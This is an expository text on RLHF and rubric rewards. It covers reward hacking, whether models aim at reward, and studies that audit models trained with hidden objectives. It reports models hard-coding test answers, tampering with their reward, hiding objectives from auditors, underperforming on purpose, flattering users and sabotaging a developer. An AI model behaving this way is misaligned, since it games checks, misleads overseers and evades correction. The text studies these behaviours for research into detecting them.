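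Rechecking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive, so the team proposed a cheaper warning sign. They put the rubric into the policy's own prompt, let it write answers y, and computed

gap = average of [log π(y | prompt) − log π(y | prompt and rubric)],

per token. The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write unprompted what it would write with the rubric in view. Under the weak grader, the training reward was still climbing at the end of the run, long after the frontier models' scores had peaked. The gap peaked within 100 steps of those scores in all four main runs, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop. It can't reveal a bad rubric, because it measures only how well the policy has absorbed the one it was given.

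Graders can favour certain kinds of answer as well as overlook faults. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a grader to see when a policy began to exploit them. In real training several biases act at once, which makes it hard to find when the exploitation starts. Checklists have the same problem. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. The team then added an item to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that asked for a direct response in a suitable tone. This was a sensible fix, but it also put the developers' own idea of a good answer into the reward for 130,000 prompts.

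Other remedies change how training uses the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of the criteria at each training step, so the policy has less to gain from exploiting any one item. It removes the same part for every answer to a prompt to keep the scores comparable. Removing 30 to 50% worked best. But dropout can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote, and Rubric 2 would still favour the long answer on average. *RubricArmor* (2026) addresses that gap more directly by repairing defects in the rubric before training.

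### How training recipes combine the signals

The documented recipes mostly add these rewards to preference training instead of replacing it. Tülu 3 goes through the three stages that Lambert describes, with verifiable rewards last. That stage raised IFEval from 81.1% to 82.4%, IFBench from 25.5% to 28.9% and AlpacaEval from 33.5% to 34.5%, so a modest amount of training on verifiable rewards needn't lower preference scores. The heavier constraint training of 2025 starts from the same preference-trained model. It reached 89.7% on IFEval, compared with 85.8% when the same data was used to train a model that had previously been trained only by imitation.

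*VerIF* (2025) combines two checks in one reward, using code for constraints such as length and a language model for others such as style. On IFEval, which is itself scored by code, training with code alone gave the lowest score, 74.7%, compared with 76.2% for the language model alone and 84.5% for both. On CFBench, a broader test of constraints, removing the code made little difference, while removing the language model cut the score from 72% to 59%.

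The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a recipe that uses verifiable rewards for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. In many of the methods that Shan and Shao survey, the rubric score replaces the preference score in the usual objective and the KL penalty stays the same, so the earlier rules about which traits training amplifies apply to rubrics unchanged.

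Developers who combine several signals into one reward also have to decide what happens when the signals conflict. Under Pyatkin's rule for a prompt with one constraint, an answer that breaks the constraint can never beat one that meets it. Simply adding the signals doesn't guarantee this. If meeting the baker's word limit adds 1 point to the preference score, the short answer beats the long one by 1.6 to 1.1, but if it adds only 0.4, the long answer wins by 1.1 to 1.0.

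## What the trained model has learned to pursue

Saying that RLHF "optimises for" the preference score can mean that training raises the average score of the model's answers, which is true by construction. It can also mean that the trained model aims at a high score and would find new ways to get one if its circumstances changed. The formulas in earlier sections support only the first meaning. They predict which answers become more probable, but a model can give the same answers for very different reasons.

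Suppose training has produced a model that answers the baker in 150 words. The model may have a habit of writing long, friendly explanations. It may aim to be useful and have wrongly learned that long answers are more useful. Or it may aim for a high score and have learned that long answers score well. All three would give the baker the same answer. To tell them apart, an experimenter could mention in the prompt that a new reward model prefers short answers. A model with the habit should still write a long answer, while a model that aims for a high score should write a short one.

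### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning generally doesn't produce models that aim at reward. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. His argument covers methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly without teaching it to predict how its environment will respond.

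In these methods, reward determines how training changes the policy. It makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and so strengthens the computations that led to them. Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations were active, such as those for recognising rubbish and steering towards the bin. The robot may later learn that the button changes its network. Turner sees no reason why it would then press the button itself, because training has never strengthened the pursuit of button presses. A robot that aims for clean floors has a reason not to press it, since doing so could turn it into a robot that no longer cleans.

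Training selects for policies that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that these policies need not pursue reward. His example is evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly pursue other things. He adds that selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for anything that always comes with it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward.

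Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the reward-maximising policy, but Turner points out that their conditions fail in practice because no real system tries every action. As noted earlier, the same limit applies to language models, since training can't amplify an answer the reference model never gives.

### Where the argument is weakest

The example of the red goal works only if reward and task coincide throughout training, and in RLHF they don't. Whenever a long answer scores higher than one that keeps to the word limit, a policy that aims to follow the instruction earns less reward than one that aims for a high score. If this happens often enough, training should favour the second policy.

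This is a good reason to doubt that RLHF produces models that aim purely at the task, but a weaker reason to expect models that aim at the score, because a model that simply had a habit of writing at length would score just as well. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, divides the motives that training could favour most into three families. A model might aim at having influence once it is deployed, or at a close cause of that influence, such as reward. It might aim at something that this influence would bring about. Or it might have a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce equally well-rewarded behaviour. Turner's account would lead us to expect the patchwork.

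Broad training is another difficulty for Turner. A model trained on recipes, tax questions and code uses its knowledge of dough on only a few tasks, but predicting what the grader would like helps on all of them, so reward would strengthen that computation far more often. Turner accepts that this could happen, though he notes that broad training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities. The outcome probably depends on how well a strategy learned on one task transfers to the others, which is an empirical question.

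Language models also differ from the robot because they are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning starts. In 2022, Turner expected computations about reward to form late, after training had developed others, but noted that he hadn't analysed pretrained language models. He has since given up that part of the argument. He now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he did then, but still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce one spontaneously.

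Some models exploit faulty tests, for instance by writing the expected outputs into a program instead of solving the problem. Critics often cite these cases, which show that training can produce behaviour its designers didn't want but give little evidence of what the models are pursuing. The coding model that Wen and colleagues rewarded for passing two simple tests could have learned to write programs that pass simple tests without representing the reward. Even a model that mentions reward in its written reasoning may be using the word as shorthand for doing well, or imitating what people have written about AI.

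Giving a model the chance to tamper with its reward is a sharper test. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic trained models on simpler kinds of gaming and found that they went on to tamper with their own reward in far fewer than 1% of trials. Turner can fairly cite this rarity as support, but the result also shows that reward tampering can appear without anyone rewarding it directly.

### Recovering a score from behaviour

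Since the training procedure doesn't settle what a model aims at, some researchers work backwards from the trained model. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that a system's behaviour would maximise. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this on two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters.

1. They trained each model with PPO against a known score that penalised toxic text, so that they had an original to compare with the recovered score.
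2. They paired non-toxic texts, representing the model after training, with toxic texts, representing it before.
3. They turned each text o into a list of numbers h(o) taken from inside the language model, and defined the recovered score as r̂(o) = w · h(o) + b.
4. They adjusted w and b to give the non-toxic text in each pair the higher score.

With x for the non-toxic text's score minus the toxic text's score, the loss for a pair was

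loss = −x if x > 0

loss = −2x if x < 0,

so a pair in the wrong order cost twice as much per point. For the main experiments the team raised this penalty and required a minimum gap between the scores.

The recovered scores classified 84.2% of held-out sentences correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. When the team used them to train a fresh copy of the smaller model, the share of prompts that led to toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, about the same as with the original score (6.7%). For the larger model, neither score made much difference. When the first round of RLHF had gone badly and left toxic and non-toxic output mixed together, accuracy for the smaller model dropped to 50%, no better than guessing.

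These figures are less informative about hidden objectives than they look. The accuracy measures agreement with toxicity labels, not with the original score. The recovered scores did slightly better on those labels than the original, so they can't be faithful copies of it. The main experiments used a public dataset of toxic and non-toxic comments in place of the output of a perfectly trained model. A smaller demonstration used the models' own output, in sentences that each ended in a polite or a rude adjective, but its recovered score ranked them only moderately well (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.40, where 1 is a perfect match). Even there, the researchers first sorted the output by toxicity. Someone who didn't already suspect a model of favouring long answers would have no reason to sort its answers by length.

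The method also finds many scores that fit the model's behaviour. Over 60 rounds of training, Joselowitz and colleagues obtained 60 versions of the smaller model's score. They compared eight that separated toxic from non-toxic text about equally well and found that some gave large rewards to harmless text while others gave large penalties to toxic text. The procedure only requires one text to outscore the other, so it can't determine by how much. Inferring a score from the policy's behaviour therefore leaves the same ambiguity as training a reward model on raters' choices. Joselowitz and colleagues regard the variety as a strength because a developer can pick the version that suits the task. That makes sense if the developer wants to train another model, but the variety doesn't help an auditor find out what this one was trained on.

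An auditor who also has the reference model could do better in principle. For an ideal policy, the gap between two answers' scores is β times the change in their log-odds, so the auditor needs to know β too. If training moved the short bread answer from even odds to 7.6 to 1, the gap was 0.41 at β = 0.2 and 2.03 at β = 1. A slight preference under heavy optimisation can therefore change the odds as much as a strong preference under light optimisation. Even the exact score would only describe what training raised. It wouldn't distinguish the model with the habit from the model that aims at the score, because the two could have identical probabilities on every training prompt.

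### Reading feedback from activations

Models may behave the same way even when their internal computations differ, so other researchers examine the models' internals. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) trained probes that use a model's activations to estimate the feedback a text would have earned during training. They use the term "learned feedback pattern" for a pattern in the activations that a model acquires during RLHF and that improves its performance on the training task.

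Their most demanding test used film reviews and a reward based on known ratings of individual words. The ratings came from VADER, a list of words that people had scored from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). The reward for a text was the sum of its words' ratings divided by five, limited to between −10 and 10. The team used PPO to train three models of up to 160 million parameters on this reward. They then used sparse autoencoders to simplify the activations of the five layers that training had changed most.

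The probe's labels came from sets of three sentences, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". The distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" served as a positive label, and the distance between those for "awful" and "okay" as a negative one. A linear probe learned to predict these labels from the activations. If the model had learned the ratings accurately, the probe's predictions should rank words in the same order as VADER.

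The probes' values barely correlated with the VADER ratings. The Kendall correlations were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09, and only the last was statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper calls that correlation high, but it is weak. The probes did better at telling good words from bad, with the right sign for 76 to 82% of positive words and 84 to 92% of negative ones, though one probe gave "precious" −0.81 when its VADER rating was +2.7. Either the models never learned such fine distinctions or a linear probe on five layers couldn't find them, and the experiment can't show which. The probes were less accurate for words that the models seldom used, which fits the first explanation.

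Marks and colleagues got much better results on a coarser test, in which a probe predicted only whether a text would have earned positive or negative feedback. The probe was right at least 99.8% of the time on four models trained with DPO, either on HH-RLHF or on comparisons that favoured toxic answers. But a language model had written the positive and negative versions of each text, and the sign of each label depended on which version the text was. The probe therefore only had to distinguish, for example, dangerous text from harmless text. A language model's activations may well separate those before any preference training, so the 99.8% is poor evidence that the probe found something the model learned from RLHF.

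Deleting features is a better check, because it tests whether they affect behaviour. GPT-4 picked the features that seemed relevant to writing positive reviews, and the team set them to zero. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. So some of these features contributed to the rewarded behaviour, but the models still showed most of that behaviour without them.

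### A planted objective and four teams of auditors

Methods like these are hard to validate on an ordinary model because nobody has an independent record of its aims. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trained a model to have a particular objective, then asked other researchers to find out what was wrong with it.

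The researchers first trained the model on documents describing systematic errors in the reward models used for RLHF, which supposedly rate certain features of answers too highly. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and also to conceal what it was doing so that an auditor couldn't find out just by asking it.

The model also exploited errors that the documents described but that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. This is the most interesting result for the question of aims, because separate habits wouldn't spread this way. A model that has only learned to write long answers doesn't start adding another feature after reading that reward models score it highly. This model behaved like the score-seeking model in the bread example, whose answers change when its information about the reward model changes. Such models are consistent with Turner's argument, since it concerns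 what ordinary training tends to produce and this training wasn't ordinary.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three uncovered the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to draw out concealed behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it didn't find the objective.

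The pattern suggests that access matters a great deal, but with four teams of differing skills, we can't tell how much each kind of access contributed. Searching the training data was also unusually helpful here because the data included documents explaining the errors the model exploited. If normal RLHF led a model to aim at the preference score, the comparisons it was trained on wouldn't describe that aim.

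The researchers planted the objective, so the game tests whether auditors can detect one. It doesn't measure how often RLHF produces such objectives by itself.

The original model wasn't public. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a version others can study. Like the original, it shows the objective in situations outside its training and resists attempts to expose that objective through prompts alone.

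### Replacing the auditors with agents

Human teams can play this auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore gave the task to language-model agents, which can start fresh each time. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to settle on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

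In one run, an agent used interpretability tools and hypothesised that the model recommended bottled water too often. When the agent asked for travel advice about Switzerland, the model told it to pack bottled water. The agents won mainly by using interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning, as the human teams had. Anthropic acknowledges that it developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, so their success rates may not carry over to other models.

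In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour they used two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to admit to it, which makes 56 models.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model. In each run, it questioned a model and submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool. The table shows the average success rate for some of the tools, each added to ordinary chat.

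| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from an automated testing tool, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many generated openings that the model must continue | 51.6% |
| Many generated prompts for the model to write the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Many generated texts for the model to complete, outside the chat format | 58.0% |

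The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, which seems to contradict the auditing game. This is partly because the agent handled evidence badly. When the agent audited a model that hard-coded answers to programming tests, a sparse autoencoder identified features for competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles. The honesty steering made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A person with the same tools might do better.

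How the researchers planted the behaviours also affected how easily they could be found. Half the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, much as in the original game, and the other half from example conversations. Text completion revealed the behaviour in over 80% of runs on the models trained on documents, presumably because they had learned to produce such documents. On the models trained on conversations, and more strictly trained not to confess, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The original game was probably fairly easy because its model was trained on documents.

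The benchmark includes behaviours from earlier sections that raters might reward. The agent found flattery easily because it appears in ordinary answers. Deference to mistaken users was harder to find. The agent found it in 17 of 64 runs using ordinary chat, and in 41 using the Petri transcripts, which contain longer conversations. One model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this through chat alone. When it had the model write users' turns, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. An auditor who only chats with a model may therefore miss sycophancy that depends on who is asking, such as the harmful advice that Williams and colleagues' model gave to a small group of users.

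Planted behaviours may be easier to detect than those that arise in normal training, because narrow training leaves clear traces in a model's activations. In some cases they may be harder to detect, because the model has been trained to resist questions about itself, which few developers do deliberately. The 58% figure is useful for comparing tools, but it isn't an estimate of how likely an audit is to succeed on a commercial model.

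Hidden underperformance was even harder to detect in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team trained five models, some of which did worse than they could under certain conditions. The auditors tried prompting the models, examining their internals and training them further, but couldn't reliably identify the ones that underperformed.

### Audits of models that developers release

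Developers now audit their own models before release. In 2025, Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4 for sycophancy and hidden goals, among other things. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI also published the results of testing each other's public models. Nobody can calculate the success rate of such audits because the number of problems they missed is unknown.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's procedure on five models, three of which had been trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of the two harmless models. The test was small, and it was fairly easy because the saboteurs had no training in concealment. The result supports the researchers' limited conclusion that the audit would notice a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage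 Anthropic. A model that aimed at the preference score would be harder to catch, since most of its answers would look helpful.

Audits also depend on the model behaving as it would in normal use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how easily one could tell Petri's audits of coding models from real use. The audits passed as real only 4.6% of the time, which rose to 32.8% when the auditor had system prompts, tools and code from real deployments. How often the models cheated on their tasks didn't change significantly, so the artificial setting apparently hadn't hidden much cheating.

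A different approach is to train a model to report on itself. In April 2026, Anthropic described introspection adapters, small additions to a model that lead it to state what behaviours it acquired in fine-tuning. The adapters also worked on models fine-tuned in very different ways from those used to train them. An auditor would still have to check each report against the model's behaviour, because a model can describe a habit correctly but give the wrong reason for it.

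## Whether preferences are the right target

If every rater were careful, the reward model predicted their choices exactly, and training produced the ideal policy, there would be no padding that only tired raters reward and no answers that exploit the reward model's quirks. The model would give the answers people choose, but people might still choose answers it shouldn't give.

### Six things an assistant could aim for

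Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets for an AI system. Each leads to a different answer in this invented case. At one in the morning, a baker pastes in a customer's review complaining that a loaf she sold as nut-free contained a piece of walnut, and types, "Give me the shortest possible reply to this."

| Target | The assistant does what… | Result |
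|---|---|---|
| Instructions | she tells it to do | "No." |
| Expressed intentions | she means it to do | One polite sentence that she could post |
| Revealed preferences | her behaviour shows she prefers | A sarcastic reply, like those she has always chosen before |
| Informed preferences | she would want if she were rational and informed | A warm apology that leaves out the walnut, because sarcasm costs her sales |
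| Interests | is objectively best for her | Advice to sleep and answer in the morning |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | A public warning to customers with nut allergies |

The row on informed preferences depends on the baker caring more about sales than about her customers' allergies. If she cared more about the allergies, with full information she would want the warning too. For most requests, several of these targets favour the same response, so a developer can go a long time without choosing between them.

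Gabriel finds fault with each target. Following instructions literally can give people what they asked for but not what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful. The preferences people reveal through their behaviour include preferences for things that hurt them and preferences about how others should live. Someone who has had few opportunities may also have learned to want little. Preferences can be cruel even when they are well informed and well reasoned. Serving someone's interests could mean helping them steal. Values can rule out theft, but somebody has to decide which values count. Gabriel favours principles that combine several targets, such as Mill's rule that people may act as they wish unless they harm others. Under that rule, the baker would get a short, polite reply that doesn't hide the walnut.

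Perfect RLHF could optimise for any of the six, depending on whom the developer asks and what they are told to judge. InstructGPT's raters had to infer what the user meant, which is closest to expressed intentions. A thumbs-up from the baker is closer to a revealed preference. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, but that doesn't rule out using comparisons from raters who are judging something else.

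The training method may also suit some values better than others. Gabriel suggests that reinforcement learning fits utilitarianism more easily than theories based on rights, because it maximises a quantity, while rights set limits that no amount of benefit can outweigh. A preference score has no such limits unless the developer adds a fixed rule, so a reply that omits an allergy warning can still score well if it is charming enough.

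### Choices that people regret

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that a company can serve people badly even if it only wants to please them. In their example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest is hoping somebody will take it away.

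They model someone scrolling through items on a media platform as two selves. The reflective self gains v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Every item also costs it W, the value of doing something else. The impulsive self moves on to the next item with probability p, whether or not the reflective self has had enough. On average, a visit has

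length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

where the benefit is the reflective self's. If it would be negative, the person doesn't visit at all.

With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, a visit lasts 5 items and the user's benefit is 5 when p = 0. At p = 0.5, the visit lasts 6 items and the benefit is 4. At p = 0.8, the visit lasts 9 items and the benefit is 1. At p = 5/6, the visit lasts 10 items and the benefit is zero. If the content becomes any more compulsive, the user quits and the visit length drops to zero. A company that maximises visit length therefore chooses p = 5/6, where its users gain nothing.

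Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this can happen even when more compulsive content is also more valuable. If v rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to 1, the benefit is highest at p = 0.55, but visits are longest at p = 0.90, where the benefit is again zero. The company can't detect the problem from visit length alone, because better content also lengthens visits.

This argument concerns media platforms and doesn't apply directly to a paid rater comparing two answers, who isn't tempted to keep consuming. It applies more to user ratings and measures of use, like those OpenAI consulted before its April 2025 update. Even there, it partly supports OpenAI's claim that people return because ChatGPT is useful. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so a return visit shows that the person expects to be no worse off for it. But the benefit may be close to zero, and the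 model assumes that people predict it correctly, which someone with a delusion may not do.

### Reasons, hard choices and the role of an assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises objections that apply even to consistent preferences. A preference only ranks one option above another, and leaves out the values and reasons behind the ranking. Suppose a rater picks the reply that warns about walnuts. A rater who chose it for honesty would probably also want the baker to admit to using frozen dough, while one who chose it for safety might not care about the dough.

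Some values are also hard to measure on a common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may think that neither option is better, but also that they aren't equally good. If they were equally good, a small bonus such as a cheaper flight would decide the choice, and for many people it wouldn't. A preference score can't represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher, and a small bonus breaks any tie.

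Suppose a model can advise this person to stay or go. Careful raters can't say which advice is better, so they choose the better-written answer, and 60% choose "stay". If the model starts out giving each answer half the time, ideal training at β = 0.2 makes it advise staying 88% of the time. Small differences in prose now determine what the model tells people to do with their lives, even though the raters, the score and the training all worked as intended.

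However, the raters might have preferred a third answer that explained what was at stake and left the decision to the person, and that answer can get a high preference score like any other. The objection therefore applies more strongly to using a score to measure how well someone's life goes than to using one to rank answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single scores for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people are willing to trade one consideration against another.

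They also point out that developers using RLHF mostly don't ask raters what they want for themselves. Raters judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, and someone who hates baking can still recognise a helpful recipe. On this view, the real target is a standard, and raters' choices are evidence about it.

Developers who miss this distinction can combine the wrong things. In one of the paper's examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers measures how many would enjoy it, not whether a developer should offer it. Likewise, if most raters don't notice that some content demeans a minority, that content will still score as harmless, even if the score predicts their verdicts perfectly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest asking the people a harm would affect most, or giving copyright holders a veto.

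They propose instead aligning each system with norms suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A good assistant wouldn't assume it knows what someone wants. It would admit that some options can't be ranked, respect the person's values even when these conflict with an immediate request, and avoid harming others. It would probably help the baker write her reply and let her decide when to go to bed, but refuse to hide the walnut.

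The proposal is less clear about ordinary instructions. If the baker's values can take priority over her request, an assistant might ignore her 30-word limit because it believes she cares more about understanding bread. The proposal would need norms for when that is allowed. Where people can't agree on norms, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree on, but someone would have to judge what those are. They present the paper as a critical review and research agenda, not a decisive argument, and it has no experiment comparing role norms with preferences as a target.

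### What the method inherited

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, explain how developers came to treat preferences as numbers to maximise. The optimisation methods came from control theory, where engineers can define success, for instance as using the least energy. The justification for representing preferences as a number came from utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's choices between gambles meet certain conditions, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, that person chooses as if maximising the average of some utility.

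RLHF inherited assumptions from both fields, including that developers can measure any preference and that a higher score means better behaviour. Lambert and colleagues list other assumptions that practitioners rely on without defending, including that changes in people's preferences over time don't matter, that choices between pairs adequately represent human values, and that a reward model contains only the preferences in its training comparisons.

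An assumption borrowed from another field can still be true, and engineers often do well with theories that are only roughly true. The list is most useful where it leads to a test. Later work has contradicted the presumption about training comparisons, since a reward model also inherits leanings from its base model. Lambert and colleagues also raise two questions that making the reward model more accurate wouldn't resolve: whether raters' preferences shift as they label many answers in a row, and whether training should give a choice about healthcare the same weight as a choice about food.

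### Which problems better practice could fix

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classify 23 problems with RLHF. They call 13 tractable, including careless or unrepresentative raters, biases from the base model, and answers that become less varied. They call the other 10 fundamental, meaning that fully overcoming them would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They describe the boundary between tractable and fundamental problems as soft.

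Careful raters, an exact score and perfect training would solve most of the tractable problems and some of the fundamental ones, such as exploitation of an imperfect score. At least four fundamental problems would remain. People can't judge some difficult tasks well, and convincing answers can mislead them. A reward function may not be able to represent one person's values, and a single function can't represent a diverse society.

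Casper and colleagues call partial observability tractable because developers can show raters everything the policy sees. The white lines that OpenAI added to its robot scene support this. But partial help can not be enough. In the CUDA example, training still favoured concealment even with a checker that caught 70% of hidden failures.

Raters also need time to use the information they have, which the hurried readers in Wen and colleagues' disputed experiment lacked. Casper and colleagues say that limited time can amount to partial observability. Their classification is right for a missing camera angle, but for a long document or a large program, the problem is hard to separate from the fundamental one that people can't judge some tasks well.

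Casper and colleagues call the failure of a single reward function to represent a diverse society fundamental. But Gölz and colleagues proved that, with one comparison per user, every method risks a substantial loss of average benefit, including methods that don't use a single score. The limit therefore comes partly from the data, and replacing RLHF wouldn't remove it. Casper and colleagues partly concede this when they call the problem a limitation of AI alignment in general. Training on personalised scores would still be RLHF, so "fundamental" fairly describes the limits of a single score for everyone, but not those of RLHF as a whole.

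### The case for preferences

Gabriel describes an agent that was rewarded for its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. It learned to drive in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A person comparing two clips would presumably have picked the boat that finished. According to Casper and colleagues, one advantage of RLHF is that people can communicate a goal without writing a reward function, which makes some kinds of exploitation less likely. Another is that judging an answer can be easier than producing one.

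Human preference judgements matter most for qualities that nobody can write down, such as what makes a story good. They are also fairly cheap to collect, since training InstructGPT took only about 40 contractors.

Besides being preferred to GPT-3, InstructGPT was more compliant and truthful, though training on demonstrations produced some of that improvement. Tülu 3 gives clearer evidence, because its compliance with checkable instructions rose during the preference stage itself. The fall in Qwen's compliance shows that such gains can reverse, but a critic who says preferences are the wrong target still has to explain why optimising for them made Tülu 3 better at following instructions.

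The alternatives also depend on human judgement. Gabriel considers systems that learn from a moral expert, from large amounts of data about people, or through simulated evolution. Somebody would still have to choose the expert, decide whose behaviour belongs in the data, or define which agent is the most moral. People also have to write the rubrics and principles and negotiate the norms. An assistant that served the baker's interests would have to judge whether she should be in bed, and she could reasonably object to a company deciding that for her.

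Comparisons give people some power to contradict the developer, because raters can reward a quality that a rubric's writer might not have thought of. But raters also work under the developer's guidelines, and their reasons mostly go unrecorded. A customer with a nut allergy could read and dispute a written rule about allergy warnings, but would find it much harder to dispute a rule that exists only as a pattern in 33,000 sets of rankings.
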